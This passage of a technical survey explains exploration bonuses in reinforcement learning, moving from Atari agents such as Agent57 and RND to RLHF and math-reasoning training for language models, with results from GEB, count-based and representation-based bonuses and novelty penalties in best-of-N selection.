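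*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the right balance can vary between tasks, stages of training and even individual states, and proposes adjusting the strength of the bonus automatically. Agent57 can change β between tasks and stages of training, but keeps it fixed within each episode. It could not, for example, use a large bonus in a new room and then turn it off while crossing a familiar one. Of these methods, Agent57 has the broadest evidence, since it was tested on 57 games with the same settings.

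### How novelty bonuses depart from optimism

An optimistic learner's bonus measures how far an action's estimated value could be below its true value. A novelty bonus instead measures how unfamiliar a screen is, even if that screen couldn't lead to a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus from random network distillation (RND) often jumped when the agent lost a life. Dying in a new way is novel but unlikely to lead to a high score.

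Theory gives little help in choosing β for RND. In UCB and MBIE-EB, the size of the bonus comes from a confidence interval. RND's prediction error is in arbitrary units and isn't an interval around any value, so no β gives it the kind of guarantee that a confidence interval provides. The designer can only try several values and compare scores.

Another difference is that R-MAX can plan a route to an action it has never tried, whereas an Atari agent receives a novelty bonus only after it reaches a new screen. The agent then learns to return to that screen, and from there it may happen on another new one. If reaching the first new screen takes a long and unlikely series of actions, the bonus doesn't help the agent get there.

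In an earlier workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues pointed out that NoisyNets trains on the real score, while an agent with a bonus trains on a substitute for it. They offered this as the reason NoisyNets kept up with ε-greedy on easy games and sometimes beat it.

Novelty bonuses work when new screens and points go together, as they do in many games. Trained on the bonus alone, NGU beat the human benchmark on Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders, partly because an agent has to stay alive to see anything new. It lost by 8.4 points in Pong, where a rally can produce new screens whoever wins the point.

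## Exploration bonuses in training language models

A language model chooses from a practically unlimited number of answers, far more than the handful of joystick actions available to an Atari agent. In bandit terms, each complete answer is an arm, and the prompt is the information the learner has before it chooses.

After a language model has learned to imitate text, its developers usually train it further on feedback about its own answers. If a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For most other requests, the model writes two answers and a person or another model picks the better one. Training on such choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They usually assume that how often the judge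 picks the higher-scoring answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the difference is 1, for example, the judge is assumed to pick that answer 73 percent of the time.

### How a model gets stuck on familiar answers

The reward model can badly misjudge strange answers, so training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a copy saved before this stage. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' answers. Here β is the weight of the penalty, not of a bonus. If the scores r are correct, the best compromise is to give each answer y the probability

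π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the reference model gives the best answer once in 1,000 attempts. The formula raises its probability to only 0.27 percent with β = 1, but to 96 percent with β = 0.1. However, the model first has to discover that the answer is good. A batch of 64 answers does not contain it 94 percent of the time, and if the judge scores some other decent answer above the rest of the batch, training makes the best one even rarer.

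*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) demonstrated this with 1,000 arms, the best of which had a very low starting probability. The learner used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It drew 64 samples and received 32 comparisons in each of 5,000 rounds, but it never sampled the best arm and ended up choosing an inferior one almost every time.

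### A bonus that cancels itself

LinUCB's bonus comes from a confidence interval, but such measures of uncertainty can take too much computation for a large language model. Several researchers therefore built optimism into the fitting of the reward model. Their method looks for scores that minimize

misfit to the comparisons − κ · (highest value that any policy could reach with these scores),

where a policy's value is its average score minus the KL penalty, and κ sets the size of the bonus. If several sets of scores explain the comparisons equally well, this should favour the most promising set, just as UCB acts on the most favourable environment.

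Li and colleagues proved that training with this bonus leads to the same set of policies as training without it. The best policy for a given set of scores is the one in the formula above, and its value is β ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's answers. Subtracting β ln Z from every score changes neither the comparisons nor the policy. After this subtraction, e^(r/β) equals π/π_ref for every answer, so Z becomes the sum of π_ref · π/π_ref, which is the sum of all the probabilities in π, or 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the bonus is zero for any κ.

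If β = 1 and the reference model gives a common answer 90 percent of the time and a rare one 10 percent, scores of 0 for the common answer and 1 for the rare one produce a bonus of 0.16. Scores of 10 and 11 produce a bonus of 10.16 but lead to the same policy. The bonus therefore measures the general level of the scores, which comparisons can't determine, and no value of κ can turn it into a preference for the rare answer.

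With some other penalties, the bonus is largest when the model matches the reference model, so raising κ reduces exploration.

The earlier methods may still have worked in practice, because their code used modified versions of the bonus. SELM, for example, subtracts the score of a reference answer from each score, which keeps the overall level of the scores fixed. The remaining term lowers the probability of the reference model's usual answers.

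### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), is a family of terms of this kind. With the KL penalty, the simplest version subtracts the average of π(y) over the reference model's answers. An answer the reference model gives half the time has 50 times as much weight in this average as one it gives 1 percent of the time. Training therefore pushes the common answer's probability down harder, and some of that probability moves to rarer answers. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to the answer the judge rejected, so it doesn't push down the probability of the preferred one.

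The theory treats an answer as uncertain if the reference model rarely gives it. This is a rough substitute for a confidence interval, since the formula contains no count of trials to shrink the bonus as evidence accumulates, and nonsense is rare too. But GPT-4 rated answers from models trained with GEB about as coherent as those from models trained with plain DPO.

The main experiments used two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three rounds of training, and a reward model as the judge. The table covers training with the KL penalty and shows how often each model's answers beat those of the model it started from. SELM, XPO and VPO are the earlier methods, as implemented in their code.

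| Training method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| DPO with the bonus that cancels | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

Over five runs, GEB beat DPO by an average of 2 to 3 points with Mistral and 1 to 2 points with Llama 3. The comparison slightly favours GEB, because the researchers tried several values of κ and reported the best, while DPO has no κ to tune.

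The gains were larger on problems chosen to need exploration. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the model Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They trained the model on the rest, then gave it 16 attempts at each test problem. Trained with DPO, it solved 58 percent of OlympiadBench problems and 23 percent of problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Trained with GEB, it solved 65 to 66 percent and 28 to 29 percent.

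The best κ depends heavily on the formula. For the three versions in the mathematics experiment, κ was 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. Li and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the ratio of the bonus term to the main training loss rather than κ itself. Performance was stable for ratios between one in a million and one in a hundred. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from the comparisons, and smaller ones gave about the same results as plain DPO.

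### When a model can explore without a bonus

The KL penalty can provide exploration by itself. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for π never changes an answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), so the model never drops an answer completely. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can therefore use its estimates without a bonus and still have logarithmic regret. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model.

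However, the regret bound includes the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1, and more than 10^43 for β = 0.01. The result is therefore compatible with earlier work, which Li and colleagues cite, showing that a learner without a bonus may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. Regret here also includes the penalty, so in the earlier example with β = 1, a learner with no regret would still give the best answer only 0.27 percent of the time.

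Wu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with six possible answers and β = 1. Regret grew at about the same rate with bonus coefficients of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, though it was slightly higher at 0. With a penalty this strong, every answer keeps at least 37 percent of its original probability, so this was an easy case for a greedy learner.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to a large family of penalties that includes KL, and compared two ways of collecting data. The first adds an optimistic bonus to the estimated rewards. The second has no explicit bonus and favours answers whose probabilities would change most if the estimated rewards changed slightly. The penalty determines the function that converts estimated rewards into probabilities, and the derivative of that function shows which answers are most sensitive. With KL the function is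 exponential and equals its own derivative, so the most sensitive answers are the ones the current policy already gives most often.

Early estimates may be badly wrong, so for at least half of its pairs, this second algorithm draws one answer from a distribution tilted toward high estimated rewards and the other from a distribution tilted toward low ones.

The optimistic algorithm's regret grows like ln T over T rounds. The shortfall of the second algorithm's final policy shrinks like 1/T. The two rates are comparable, because the sum of 1/t over T rounds grows like ln T. But the second guarantee applies only when T is large enough, and it doesn't limit what the learner loses while collecting data.

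The optimistic algorithm has to calculate the uncertainty in every round, which can take a lot of computation, and its theoretical bonus is large. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, 10,000 rounds and a 5 percent chance of error, the bonus coefficient is about 14. In simulations with ten possible answers, Wu and colleagues set it to 0.1. The derivative-based algorithm did best, and a greedy learner was competitive.

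An explicit bonus therefore isn't necessary if the KL penalty is strong enough to keep every useful answer reasonably likely. With a weak penalty, the guarantee for greedy learning has little practical value, and some training on checkable answers uses no KL penalty. These simulations also didn't involve a language model, so only training experiments can show whether bonuses help in practice.

### Rare final answers in mathematics

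GRPO, a common method for training on checkable answers, samples a group of answers to each question. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, all the answers in a group of eight are wrong 99 percent of the time. Every answer then gets a score of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

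In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared GRPO with drawing the same number of answers from the untrained model. GRPO solved training questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer. As the model concentrated on the correct answers to questions it had solved, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied, so it was less likely to solve them.

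A model can write the same reasoning in many ways, but it usually reaches only a limited number of final answers. The untrained models averaged fewer than 50 different answers per question, even over many samples. Song and colleagues could so count how often each final answer had appeared and add a bonus of c/√N for an answer that had appeared N times. They trained the model only on the reasoning, not the final answer, because otherwise it could have earned the bonus by putting a new number at the end of the same reasoning.

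Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with an exploration bonus on 7,500 competition problems, and Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,840 harder ones. The bonus helped the models solve more training problems, but it didn't reliably improve their test results on other competition problems.

They explain that a UCB bonus is meant to compensate for uncertainty about an arm's reward. In mathematics, one check settles whether an answer is right, yet after 100 wrong attempts the same answer still earns a tenth of the original bonus, so the model over-explores. One remedy was to subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, for example, an answer's bonus is positive the first few times it appears and negative after the fourth. This version consistently improved test results. In most settings it had the highest pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for every k up to 32.

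Counting over the whole of training doesn't guarantee varied answers at any one time. The model could fill a group with copies of the answer it has given least often so far. Song and colleagues therefore tried penalizing each answer for every copy of it in the same group. On unsolved questions, this raised the average number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4, compared with 4.9 under the count-based bonus. The penalty was less effective than the count-based bonus at solving training questions, but by the end of training it gave better results when the model had many attempts at each test question.

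### Bonuses from the model's internal representations

Counting final answers doesn't work for essays or computer programs, which can be different every time. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) measured novelty from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it uses to predict each next piece of text. They averaged these lists over an answer and used the average as the answer's features. Their bonus is the square of LinUCB's, so it is large when an answer's features differ from those of earlier answers.

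The first test of the bonus involved no training. For most tasks, a model wrote 6,400 answers to each question, and the algorithm repeatedly picked the one least like those it had already picked. The test measured how many picks a checker had to examine before finding a correct answer. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the bonus improved checking efficiency by more than 50 percent over random picks on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming tasks and an arithmetic puzzle. The improvement was largest on the hardest questions.

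In a test with protein sequences, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 6.7, although the checks used a computer prediction instead of laboratory work. This method reduces the number of checks but not the computation, because the model has to write all the answers first.

The bonus did not help the weakest models, or even made them worse, probably because their hidden states describe the answers less well. It also failed when Tuyls and colleagues made sampling much more random. They suspect that incoherent answers then looked novel without being correct.

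In another version, the bonus influenced each word as the model wrote it. With coefficients of 0.5 and 1, the model at first solved fewer of 200 hard problems than it did with ordinary sampling, and it solved more only after roughly 500 to 650 attempts per problem.

The training experiments added 0.01 times the bonus to the reward in GRPO. The bonus was at most 1, so it could add no more than 0.01 to a correct answer's reward of 1. The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight answers per question and no KL penalty. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts per question as a model trained with plain GRPO did with 256. With many attempts, plain GRPO did worse than the untrained model, but the bonus prevented this decline. The bonus made each training step take about 37 percent longer.

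The coefficient of 0.01 can have more influence than its size suggests. If all eight answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of the bonus, and the standard form of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels the coefficient. The same would happen if all eight were wrong, and training would then strongly reinforce some wrong answers just for being unusual. This may be why Tuyls and colleagues got worse results when they added the bonus when all the answers were wrong. They switched it off in those cases, so it can't directly help with questions the model never solves. It may help indirectly by keeping answers to solved questions varied, since Song and colleagues found that a loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones.

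### When unusual answers need a penalty

An optimistic learner corrects its overestimates only if it finds out how good its choices were. A checker provides this feedback in mathematics, and new comparisons provide it in preference training. But developers also use reward models where no new feedback arrives. For example, in best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest.

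When the highest-scoring answer is chosen, the choice depends more on the reward model's errors as the number of answers grows. Suppose 512 answers are equally good. The scores of 500 typical answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, while those of 12 unusual answers have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest error is then about 3 on average among the typical answers and about 4.9 among the unusual ones, so an unusual answer usually scores highest although it is no better than the others. A bonus for unusual answers would make this worse, because nobody judges the chosen answer and corrects its score.

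Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtracted a penalty for unusual answers. They measured novelty by prediction error, as in random network distillation, but trained the predicting network to match layers of the reward model instead of a network with random weights. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct choices at different penalty weights, where 0 uses only the reward model and 1 uses only the penalty.

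| Weight of the penalty | Best result for any N | Result for N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

A penalty that is too weak leaves most of the damage at N = 512, while one that is too strong lowers the result by only about a point. When the predicting network had to match random weights, as in the original method, the best result for N = 512 was 74.9 percent.

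The best weight depends on how reliable the reward model is. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model alone chose a correct answer only 1.7 percent of the time with N = 512. Adding the penalty raised this to 11 percent, but the penalty alone reached 22 percent. The penalty alone also did best on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On both sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the predicting network only on answers to GSM8K questions.
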